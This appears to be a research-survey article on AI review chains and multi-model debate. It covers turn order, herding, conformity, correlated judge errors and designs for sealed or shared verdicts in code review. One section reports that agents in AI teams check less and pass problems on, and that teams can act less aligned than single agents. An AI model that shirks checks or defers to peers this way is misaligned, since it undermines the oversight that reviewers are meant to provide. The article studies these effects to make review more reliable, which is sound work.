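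The researchers tested ten pairings of models, such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash, on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, ranging from algebra to graduate-level science. They also asked each model every question alone. On about 45% of the questions, the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the team chose one of the two. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the team chose that model's answer.

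| | Accuracy | Strong model's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 41.3% | |
| Strong model alone | 62.3% | |
| Team, strong model last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Team, strong model last and told to be less agreeable | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Team, strong model first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

Junior-first order therefore reduced the strong model's influence by 21 points and the team's accuracy by 2.3 points. Average accuracy was higher with senior-first order on all four benchmarks.

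But junior-first teams still scored four points higher than the strong model working alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that the weak models contributed useful information. The strong model may instead have improved because it answered four times rather than once. To rule this out, the researchers would have to let the strong model reconsider its own answer three times without the weak models.

The teams probably also did much better than they would have in a blind vote. Two copies of the same weak model usually make the same mistakes, so they would have outvoted the strong model whenever it disagreed with them, and the majority would have scored little more than the weak model's 41%.

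The loss of accuracy was small partly because the strong model was sometimes wrong. By speaking first, it won 21% of the disagreements that it would otherwise have lost, or roughly one question in ten overall. If it had been right on nearly all of those questions, accuracy would have risen by much more than 2.3 points.

Turn order had less effect on influence when the strong model was far better than its partners. For each extra point of difference in solo accuracy, the advantage of speaking first shrank by about 0.4 points. The difference in team accuracy did not shrink measurably.

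### What the opening turn changes

In the debate with the strong model last, the turns run weak, weak, strong, weak, weak, strong, and so on, while in the debate with the strong model first, they run strong, weak, weak, strong, weak, weak. Apart from the start and the end, this is the same cycle, so the debates differ only in who opens and who closes.

At the start, only the first speaker answers independently. A strong model that speaks third has already read two answers, which probably match because they come from the same model. The strong model may defer to those answers because they came first or because it is outnumbered, and this experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

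When the strong model speaks last, its final argument can't persuade the two weak models, which together hold the majority, because they have already given their final answers. When it speaks first, both weak models read its final argument before they settle on an answer.

This matters for review chains because many do not take a majority vote. If the strong model goes last and its verdict is final, the result does not depend on whether it sways the other models. The harm from putting it last would then depend on how often it abandons its own correct answer, which the influence figures do not measure separately.

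Xu and colleagues also did not try the strong model in the middle, where Alpern and Chen's optimal order would put it.

### A less agreeable last speaker

The researchers then kept the strong model last and tried to make it harder to sway. They told it that it was low in agreeableness, the tendency to accommodate other people's views, and described how to behave accordingly. This recovered nearly half of the lost influence and 1.6 points of accuracy. The same instruction hardly changed the model's accuracy when it worked alone, so the gain came from how it handled the debate.

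Telling the weak models to be less agreeable lowered the team's accuracy by 2.4 points, and telling the strong model to be more agreeable lowered it by 5.1 points. Telling every reviewer to stand firm could therefore do harm, because some of them ought to give way.

Giving the strong model more influence also did not always make the team more accurate. When the researchers made the strong model less agreeable and the weak models more agreeable, the strong model's influence rose to 71.4%, but the team's accuracy was 67.2%, lower than when they changed only the strong model. The weak models had presumably stopped defending some correct answers.

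### When the last opinion in a list counts most

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that later opinions have more influence, which looks like the opposite result. In their debates, ten copies of a model first answered a question independently. Each copy then read a list of the others' answers and reasoning and answered again. The researchers changed only the order of the list.

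Putting the correct answers at the end raised accuracy for most of the nine models tested. On logic questions, accuracy rose from 41% to 64% for Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, and from 87% to 90% for GPT-4o mini. For Qwen-Plus, one of the strongest in the group, accuracy stayed at 94%.

Position mattered even when the later opinions were wrong. On three questions, a model received 40 correct opinions followed by incorrect ones. About 20 incorrect opinions were enough to move the result halfway to the wrong answer.

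Zhang and colleagues rearranged opinions that the models had already formed, so the order could affect only how a reader weighed them. Xu and colleagues changed the speaking order, and therefore what the later speakers wrote. An opening speaker can shape the second and third opinions even if each reader gives most weight to the opinion it read last.

A review chain could favour both the first opinion and the last, at different stages. Suppose three models review the payment code one after another, and a fourth reads their notes and decides. The first reviewer may influence what the second and third write, and the fourth may then give too much weight to the third note because it comes last.

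A designer who doesn't know the correct answer cannot deliberately put it last, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. This produced smaller gains, of up to about ten points. They also compared debate with a form of blind voting, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. On logic questions, four of the nine models did worse in an ordinary debate than in this vote. For one of them, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 87% with the vote and 76% with the debate. Reading other opinions can therefore lower accuracy, even when every participant has first answered alone.

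### Hit songs in parallel worlds

Three or ten models are too few to show whether an early lead keeps growing. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested populations of hundreds of models. They copied the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts divided people into separate "worlds" and let them choose among 48 songs by unknown bands. In some worlds, people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

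In the copy, 13 language models chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they saw only as titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each model, the researchers ran one world of 1,440 agents who saw no recommendation counts. They also ran eight worlds of 720 agents each, who saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and another eight that also listed the most recommended songs first.

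The first measure, divergence, captures how far the counts pulled recommendations away from independent taste. If song *i* receives a share *p*ᵢ of the recommendations in a world with counts and *q*ᵢ in the world without them, the divergence is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the shares match. With only two songs, a shift from 50:50 to 80:20 would give a divergence of 0.19. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between pairs of worlds that started out the same.

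Showing agents the counts raised both measures for all 13 models. Average divergence was about nine times the human level when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted by popularity. For every model, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did.

People's early mistakes also tended to fade. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with counts, later choices matched independent taste more closely than earlier ones. The models' favourites had some connection with independent taste, but it did not consistently grow stronger as more agents took part.

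Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is rough. The people listened to music, sampled as many songs as they wanted and downloaded the ones they liked, while the models read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. A fair comparison would need people to do the same task as the models.

The comparison between models is more reliable, since all 13 did the same task. More capable models generally diverged less. In the sorted worlds, the correlation between divergence and a general capability score was −0.85. With counts alone, it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. The eight models that answered without extended reasoning diverged two to three times as far as the five that reasoned first. The reasoning models also tended to have the highest capability scores, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning or capability reduces divergence. In the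 sorted worlds, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

A song has no correct rating, so herding here does not mean that the agents were wrong. The agents also chose with little information, since the 48 titles revealed almost nothing about the songs. When the agents could read 12 songs instead of four, both measures fell, but the same pattern remained. The closest parallel in code review is a model that decides which files to open based on how many earlier reviewers flagged them. Later reviewers may then never open a file that no early reviewer flagged.

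### Private evidence that contradicts the group

A cascade forms only when voters set their own evidence aside, which some models seem slow to do. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) simulated buyers deciding whether to purchase a new car. Each agent saw what earlier buyers had done and received a private message of known reliability. Compared with Bayes' rule, agents reacted too weakly to messages that confirmed what they already believed and too strongly to messages that contradicted it. They therefore needed a stronger public belief than a perfectly rational buyer would before ignoring their own message.

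This habit makes individual agents less accurate but can help the group, because their choices keep revealing what they know. However, it would stop the cascade in the earlier example only if the reviewer treated their own reading, which is 70% reliable, as more than 84.5% reliable.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how much weight nine models gave to a private clue and to the verdicts of advisers. Each model received one clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, some labelled human and others AI. The clue and each adviser were equally reliable, and the prompt stated how reliable. In the table, a weight of 1 means the model used the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. A weight above 1 means it relied on the evidence too much, and a weight below 1 means it relied on it too little. The last column shows how reliable an adviser would have to be to justify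 the weight the model gave it.

| Task | Stated reliability | Weight on own clue | Weight on advisers | Reliability implied for an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

When the evidence was poor, the models relied much more on the advisers than on their own clue. In the medical task, they relied slightly more on the advisers. They relied more on the clue only in the investment task, where the evidence was best. When one adviser contradicted the clue and the two should have cancelled out, the models followed the clue 40% of the time in the legal task and 61% of the time in the investment task.

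The paper interprets the legal result as something like social pressure, which takes over when a question is very uncertain. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. The models may have treated every adviser as moderately reliable, whatever the prompt said, which would lead them to overrate a 55% adviser and underrate a 70% one. The tasks differed in subject as well as reliability, so some of the difference could come from how models think about lawyers and investors. Labelling the adviser as human or AI made no measurable difference to the weight the models gave it.

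### Debaters who argue without changing their answers

Models can also keep their answers almost regardless of what the others say. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions about politics and society. The models included several versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each model first answered alone, then replied to the others' arguments.

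The models' final choices matched their first ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons, but their stated agreement was much less stable. They reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Judging these debates by their tone would therefore greatly overestimate how often the models changed their minds.

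One reason is that the models had little to disagree about. Even without instructions about tone, most replies reported strong agreement. Qian therefore secretly told one model to oppose whatever the other had just said. The other model then reported disagreement 76% of the time instead of 26%, but it changed its answer only slightly more often (in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates).

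Having already answered seems to have made a large difference. When Qwen3.8-27B saw only the question, it gave the option it went on to hold an average probability of 46%. When the text also included its own earlier answer, the probability was 93%. For Inkling, the figures were 78% and 99%. Deutsch and Gerard's students similarly conformed less after writing their answers down, although a model may simply tend to continue a text consistently.

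The models sometimes changed their answers in response to an argument. Models that reported strong agreement with an objection changed their answers in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, though each group had only 16 to 20 such cases. One model switched after its partner pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question. Qian suggests that useful objections like this are rare because all the models start with the same information, and that giving them different information or tools might help more than telling them to disagree.

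### Checking less in a team

Information that others share the task may also lead a model to do less, whatever those others have concluded. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the standard example, Darley and Latané's 1968 experiments, people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed other bystanders were present.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) describes how a team of AI agents can accomplish more than one agent but still act badly as a group, even when each agent received safety training. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work by looking for the cause. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap between teams and single agents came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed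 them on.

Srinivasan and colleagues had agents hold group chats and criticise one another's work, but the results were inconsistent. Teams improved when one agent became the safety lead, or when a coordinator published a specification of what safe work required. Both changes make it harder for an agent to assume that a problem is someone else's responsibility. Naumov and Tao, who defined the problem differently, similarly concluded in 2025 that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility.

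In the payment example, each of three reviewers might notice that the code handles timeouts oddly and leave it to the others. All three approvals would then be worthless as evidence about the timeouts, even if no reviewer had read another's verdict and they had reviewed in the perfect order. The inspectors who checked circuit boards after a robot also paid less attention, but they could see the robot's marks. An agent in a team may leave problems to its colleagues merely because its prompt mentions them.

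### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what each model knew before it met the others' opinions, and in what it could learn from them.

| Experiment | Who answered alone first | What the models saw of others | Effect of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Only the opening speaker | Answers and reasons | Large advantage for the opening speaker |
| Zhang and colleagues | Everyone | Answers and reasons, in a list | Later items weighed more, especially with small models |
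| Hashemi and colleagues | Nobody in the worlds with counts | Running totals | Large, and smaller for capable models |
| *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* | Nobody | Verdicts | Too much weight on poor advisers, too little on better ones |
| Qian | Everyone | Answers and reasons | Very few changes of answer |

Answering first probably helps a model keep its own view, as it seemed to help the conference reviewers and the radiologists. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in Zhang and colleagues' debates also answered first and still changed their answers a great deal. Most of those models were small or old, while Qian's were recent. Zhang's questions also had right answers, so a model could learn from another model's reasoning that it had made a mistake. On a question of opinion, another model's argument cannot prove the first answer wrong.

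Whether a model can work out the answer for itself seems to matter in other studies too. Hashemi and colleagues review experiments in which models saw the answers of invented peers. In one, by Zhu and colleagues, models followed their peers more when initially unsure, and when the peers were numerous, unanimous and confident. In another, by Hussain and Nielbo, most ways of making 23 models resist wrong peers also made them ignore right ones. Extended reasoning helped models both resist wrong peers and follow right ones, but only on questions whose answers they could derive. The trade-off remained on questions that depended on recalling a fact and on very difficult science questions.

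This would also explain why capable models herded less over songs, if they formed clearer preferences from the titles and lyrics. A strong model may still defer to an earlier verdict, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when the verdict came from a supposed expert. A claim of expertise gives a model a reason to defer that a count of strangers' recommendations does not.

Showing the reasons behind an answer can help or hurt. A bare count does not show how many of the people or models counted were copying others. A reader can check a written argument, which may be how the junior-first teams beat their strongest member. But in another experiment in the same review, Qu and colleagues found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer spoiled more correct answers than peers who agreed on the right answer corrected wrong ones. If the reader does not check a written argument, it may only make a mistake more persuasive.

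The number of rounds matters because a model can recover from a bad start only if it gets another turn. Xu and colleagues chose four rounds after a pilot study in which accuracy and agreement had largely stopped changing by the fourth. The song agents had one turn each and could not withdraw a recommendation, so only later agents could correct an early error. Most review chains are closer to the song experiment, since each model usually reads a change only once. The advantage of speaking first might be larger in these chains, because the strong model would have no later round to persuade the others, or smaller, because it would hear the weak models' case only once.

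Researchers could test part of this by repeating Xu and colleagues' two orders but having all three models write down an answer before reading each other's. If the advantage of speaking first disappeared, it would have come mainly from models that had not yet settled on an answer. If it remained, the order would matter even among reviewers that had each done the work themselves.

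## Whether hiding verdicts makes AI reviewers independent

Hiding verdicts stops reviewers from copying one another, but not from making the same mistakes. The Tosefta's rule that a teacher and student sometimes share one vote could also apply to two models trained on much of the same text, since both may approve the same unsafe retry logic.

Blind review is also harder to arrange than it sounds. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examines the logs of a software project in which one AI agent managed the work and another reviewed it. Of 81 recorded prompts to the reviewer, 39 contained extra text from the managing agent, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a prompt that left out every earlier verdict and figure but gave the reviewer a list of files, two of which contained the figures. That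 review found six problems that six fully briefed rounds had missed. But the blind prompt was tried only once, with no comparison, so a seventh briefed round might have done as well.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Measuring shared mistakes requires judges who work alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. No model saw another's answer. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

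Individual judges were wrong between 28% and 36% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do:

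n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make errors on the same items. Three reviewers count as three votes when φ is 0, as two when it is 0.25, and as one when it is 1. Kohli's judges had a φ of 0.391, so the nine of them counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

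In the payment example, each blind reviewer approves 20% of flawed changes. Together they let through 4% only if their errors are unrelated. If their errors on flawed changes have correlation φ, they let through 0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8, which is about 10% when φ is 0.391.

Unanimous answers were also wrong more often than they would have been if the judges were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent judges, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

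Some of this may come from the test itself. People often disagree about these sentences, so all nine models could be marked wrong together because they read the labels more strictly than most people do. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 1.99.

Kohli tried to recover the lost information by giving some judges' votes more weight. The most reliable methods closed no more than 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli tested only classification tasks, though, and warns that errors in code review may overlap to a different degree.

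### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing models from different developers did little to make errors more independent in Kohli's panel. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The pair with the highest correlation, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. Their judges chose the better of two responses, again without seeing one another's choices. The table shows results for 400 pairs:

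| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that level, when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each question barely changed the correlations among leading models. Mislabelled questions may explain part of the correlation, since every judge that answered them correctly would be marked wrong.

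A leading model and a small one shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding small models therefore raised the number of effective votes, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes does not predict a majority's accuracy; votes cast at random would be independent but uninformative.

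Models can also resemble each other in how readily they give a definite verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had several models check 300 claims against the same evidence. They scored the overlap in two models' errors from 0, the overlap expected by chance given the models' accuracy, to 1, errors on exactly the same claims. A large Qwen model scored 0.78 with a large Gemma model from another company, but only 0.52 with a smaller Qwen. Both large models often answered that there was not enough evidence, while the smaller Qwen gave a definite verdict more readily.

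AI reviewers also tend to favor work by models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of open models, all several generations old. Judges gave responses from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same responses. Much of this preference was correlated with how predictable the judge found the text. If the model that wrote the payment code and the model reviewing it come from the same family, the reviewer may be too lenient even if it hasn't seen anyone's verdict.

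### A second look by the same model or another

A single AI review often misses errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review code changes that passed a benchmark's tests but were wrong by a stricter standard. Every model accepted at least 45% of these changes at every effort setting. A company that wants a second review can run the same model again in a fresh session or pay for a different model.

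*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors when it reviewed the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. A second review by Claude in a new session raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85 (56.7%).

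Song ran each kind of review three times, and these totals come from the best pair of each kind. The worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, still more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

The Claude reviews in the comparison survive only as files that another AI session transcribed, with no original output to check them against. In one run of a related condition, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that run and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified. The automatic scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it matched keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

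Even with perfect records, the mixed pair's advantage could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the two models being different. On the 29 pieces with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried the pairing in both directions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer could not run the code, but could rewrite it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

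| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Using a different model as the reviewer isn't enough to improve a draft. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failed programs but broke 13 working ones. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five working ones. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts considerably, so a fresh review by the same model can be worthwhile when the first attempt leaves a lot to correct.

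Claude's unreviewed programs passed slightly more often than programs GPT-5.5 wrote and Claude reviewed, and they cost about half as much. In this case, it was better to have Claude write the code than review it. A reviewer that could only approve or reject programs would not have broken any, though a weak one might have rejected good ones.

### Reviewers in parallel and in series

Blind reviewers can all examine the same version at once, or they can take turns, with the author revising the work between reviews. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on command-line tasks done by AI agents running on seven different models. A cheaper model, acting as critic, ran its own checks on the finished work and sent its findings back for revision.

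| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics in parallel | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Two rounds in series | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics in parallel | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| Four rounds in series | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics working in parallel did nearly as well as four successive rounds and cost 19% less. The critics cost about $0.14 either way. The saving came from the author, which received all the findings together and revised once instead of starting work again after every round.

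All the critics were the same model, so they probably missed many of the same mistakes, which may be why adding three more gained only three points. In serial review, a later round can catch a mistake that an earlier repair introduced, an advantage only partly visible in these averages. Results also varied a lot by author model. A second round raised the share of tasks solved from 59.5% to 70.2% for Qwen3.7-Max but lowered it from 60.7% to 58.3% for Kimi-K2.7-Code.

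When nobody fixes the work between reviews, the main reason to have blind reviewers work one after another is to save money, since the company can skip the more expensive review after an early rejection.

### What a reviewer loses by not seeing earlier findings

Hiding a bare verdict from the second reviewer loses very little, because the final approver can still combine the two verdicts. Hiding a finding loses more, because somebody has to read it alongside the code to tell whether it is right.

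One example shows how useful a critic's specific finding can be. Qwen3.7-Max had rewritten an old COBOL program in Python, and its version passed all the checks it had run. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old record format had none. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the error, fixed it and passed the final test. If the critic had said only "reject", Qwen3.7-Max would have had to search the whole program again.

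Showing findings could also save work. In Song's experiment, about half of the distinct findings from two fresh Claude sessions appeared in both. A reviewer shown those findings could concentrate on the rest of the code. A model might not do this, but in Spadini's experiment, seeing an earlier comment at least did not make developers worse at finding other types of bug.

An earlier finding also narrows the reviewer's task. "Does this function check the length of its input?" is easier to answer than "Is this code safe?" But this helps only if the reviewer actually looks, which Liu and Gao's models often failed to do after a false assurance.

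### Sharing the evidence without the verdict

One compromise is to pass on the first reviewer's findings without its verdicts. In the payment example, "approve, four out of five" is a verdict. "The retry logic looks correct" is also a verdict, on a smaller part of the code, though it may sound like evidence. "This function sends the payment again after a timeout, and here is a test that triggers it" gives the next reviewer something to check. Leaving out the score is the easiest to justify, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that even random scores shifted judges' marks.

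Pavlíček and colleagues came close to testing this compromise with a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two models quote passages as evidence for or against a claim, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads the claim, the full set of passages and the quotations, but isn't told whether each quotation was offered for or against the claim. The software counts a quotation only if the auditor reads it the same way as the model that proposed it.

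The auditors and the software's rules together accepted only about half of the quotations. Most of the rest were rejected because the auditor thought they neither supported nor refuted the claim. But none of the auditors were told what each quotation was meant to prove. Without a comparison group that was told, the experiment cannot show how much withholding this information helped.

The Tribunal's results were good but no better than those of a simpler method. With one small Qwen model in every role, it reached no decision on almost half of the 300 claims and was right on 78% of the rest. Using a single judge's verdicts for the undecided claims brought the total to 195 correct answers, compared with 186 for the judge alone. Asking the same judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking a majority vote gave 196 with a similar amount of computation.

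Errors shared by the proposers and the auditor also went uncaught. In one test, the researchers replaced the relevant evidence with passages about other claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both proposers quoted an unrelated passage about "a prank website called React 365" as a refutation. The auditor, which was the same model, made the same mistake even though nobody had told it what the passage was supposed to prove. A larger Qwen auditor rejected the quotation, but overall neither a larger auditor nor one from another model family made the Tribunal's decisions more reliable.

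A reviewer given an earlier reviewer's evidence without the verdict also needs to see the original work. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had a model compare two answers and write down their strengths and errors without choosing a winner. A second call then chose using only those notes. Compared with a single call that noted the evidence and chose with both answers in view, this lowered agreement with human preferences by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 points for GPT-5. The choices also changed more often when the two answers swapped places. Singh changed several things at once, including the number of calls, but the most likely cause is that the second call lacked information the notes had left out.

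It is less clear whether to hide other people's claims about the original work from a reviewer who has it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues told some critics to work from the task's requirements alone and others to examine the author's assumptions and claims as well. On the command-line tasks, the first group's reviews raised the success rate by about one point more than the second group's. On software repairs, the first group's reviews did 1.5 points better when critics saw only the changes to the code, but 2.2 points worse when critics also saw a full record of the author's work. These differences are too small and inconsistent to favour either instruction. The claims also came from the work's author rather than from another reviewer, whom a critic may be more inclined to trust.

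A reviewer's findings can reveal its verdict even when the verdict is withheld. If the first reviewer passes on a test showing that the code charges a customer twice, its opinion is obvious, but this does little harm because the second reviewer can run the test. An approval is a bigger problem, because a reviewer that found nothing wrong has no findings to pass on, and an empty list reveals its verdict as clearly as the word "approve". It could instead list the tests it ran and the parts of the code it read, so that the next reviewer knows what has not been checked. A model might still treat a long list of passed tests as a sign that the code is sound.

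## How to order, seal and test an AI review chain

The team that runs the payment chain must decide what each reviewer sees, who goes first, and how to test the arrangement. Courts and committees have rules for all three, but some address problems that software doesn't have.

### Which institutional reasons apply to AI

Anchoring and lost information apply directly, since neither depends on ambition or fear.

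AI reviewers mostly have no reason to fear a superior. A court-martial's secret ballot protects a lieutenant from what the colonel might do later, but nobody can punish a model call that has already ended. Permanent secrecy would therefore protect no one, and the team would lose its record of which reviewer tends to be right, so it should log every verdict under the name of the model that gave it. There are two exceptions. If a developer trains a model by rewarding it for matching the senior reviewer, the model may learn to guess that reviewer's opinion. And if the last approver is an engineer, that person may still worry about how the verdict will affect their career.

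Rank can influence models even without fear, as it did when Brown and colleagues' notes cited an expert. Shahriar and colleagues cite research in which language models rated identical papers higher when they were attributed to elite institutions. The prompts should therefore leave out titles, seniority and model names, but the log should still record who reviewed what.

A developer can start a fresh copy of the model that never saw the earlier verdict. By contrast, a judge who has heard the presiding judge's opinion cannot forget it, and Elmore and colleagues had to wait at least a year before showing doctors the same biopsies again. The developer can also ask two copies about the same change, one with the earlier approval and one without, and compare their answers.

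A fresh copy of a model has the same blind spots as the original. Song compared reviews done in a new session with reviews done in the session that had produced the work. New sessions scored 28.6% and the original sessions 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

### What every reviewer should receive

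Each reviewer in the designs below gets the same basic message. It contains the requirements (for example, that a customer must never pay twice for one order) and the code change, and gives access to a copy of the program for running tests. It also includes instructions to return a verdict, a line number and a test for each flaw, and a list of what the reviewer checked.

This is close to the setup that worked best in Zhang and colleagues' study of critics for coding agents. A critic that started in a fresh context raised the share of command-line tasks solved by 6 to 9.5 percentage points and increased total cost by 13% to 25%. Giving the critic a full record of the coding agent's work made it 29% to 43% more expensive without consistently improving the results, so Zhang and colleagues recommend sending only the requirements and the changes.

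Reviewers should still see the requirements when earlier verdicts are hidden from them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that could not see what an answer was supposed to do. In two repeat runs, revising answers to fit such a judge's reports lowered scores on an instruction-following test by 8 and 12 points. When the judge could see the requirements, revision raised scores by 5 and 6.5 points.

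### Four designs for the payment chain

In an open chain with the weaker reviewer first, the small model gets only the basic message. The larger model gets the same message plus the small model's output, such as "approve, four out of five, the retry logic looks correct". If the stronger reviewer goes first, the larger model gets only the basic message, and the small model also gets the larger model's output.

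When verdicts are sealed, both models get only the basic message. A program holds the first verdict until the second arrives, then gives both to the approver, much like the FDA's simultaneous public vote.

The last design adds one round of revision. If the sealed verdicts disagree, each reviewer gets a second message with the other's findings and tests, but no score, name or overall verdict. If a reviewer found nothing, the other gets its list of checks instead. Each reviewer must try to reproduce or refute the findings, then return a final verdict and give a reason for any change. The program saves both rounds.

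The message could also leave out the argument behind a finding. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a staged process for finding software defects, agents that try to refute a suspected flaw see the claim but not the proposing agent's reasoning. A critic from another model family later gets only a short summary and a few starting points in the code. That critic eliminated about five false alarms that had survived the earlier stages.

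One revision is probably enough. Song describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false positives by 62%. That model was repeating its own review rather than responding to another reviewer's, but the result suggests that more rounds may not help.

### How many flaws get through

Suppose 100 of the next 1,000 changes are flawed. The small model catches 80 of the flaws and misses 20. The larger model, working blind, catches 60% of those 20, so 8 get through.

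In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test on marketing messages, GPT-4.1 made 48% fewer corrections when it saw an earlier wrong label. If seeing the small model's approvals had the same effect on the larger model, its catch rate on the flaws the small model missed would fall from 60% to about 31%. It would catch 6 of the 20 and miss 14.

The true number could well be lower. The 48% is a relative drop, measured in one model on one task that was not code review. In absolute terms, GPT-4.1's correction rate fell by only 10 percentage points, and with the same fall here, 10 flaws would get through. With a fall of 19 points, the largest that Liu and Gao found with false assurances about code, 12 would get through.

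To compare the two orders, suppose that the larger model also catches 72 of the 80 flaws the small one catches, or 84 in total. If it goes first, it misses 16. The small model would catch 8 of those blind, but only about 4 after seeing an approval, so 12 get through. In general, the number that get through is

flaws both miss + (share of corrections lost × flaws only the second reviewer catches).

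This gives 8 + 0.48 × 12 ≈ 14 with the small model first and 8 + 0.48 × 8 ≈ 12 with the larger one first. An earlier approval does the most harm when the second reviewer has the most to add.

If the larger model ignored the small model's approvals and the small model copied the larger one's, as in the simplest models of voting, putting the small model first would let through 8 flaws instead of 16. But strong models sometimes defer too. In this example, the small model should go first only if the share of corrections the larger model loses by deferring is less than two-thirds of the share the small model would lose. Xu and colleagues' debates also slightly favoured putting the stronger model first.

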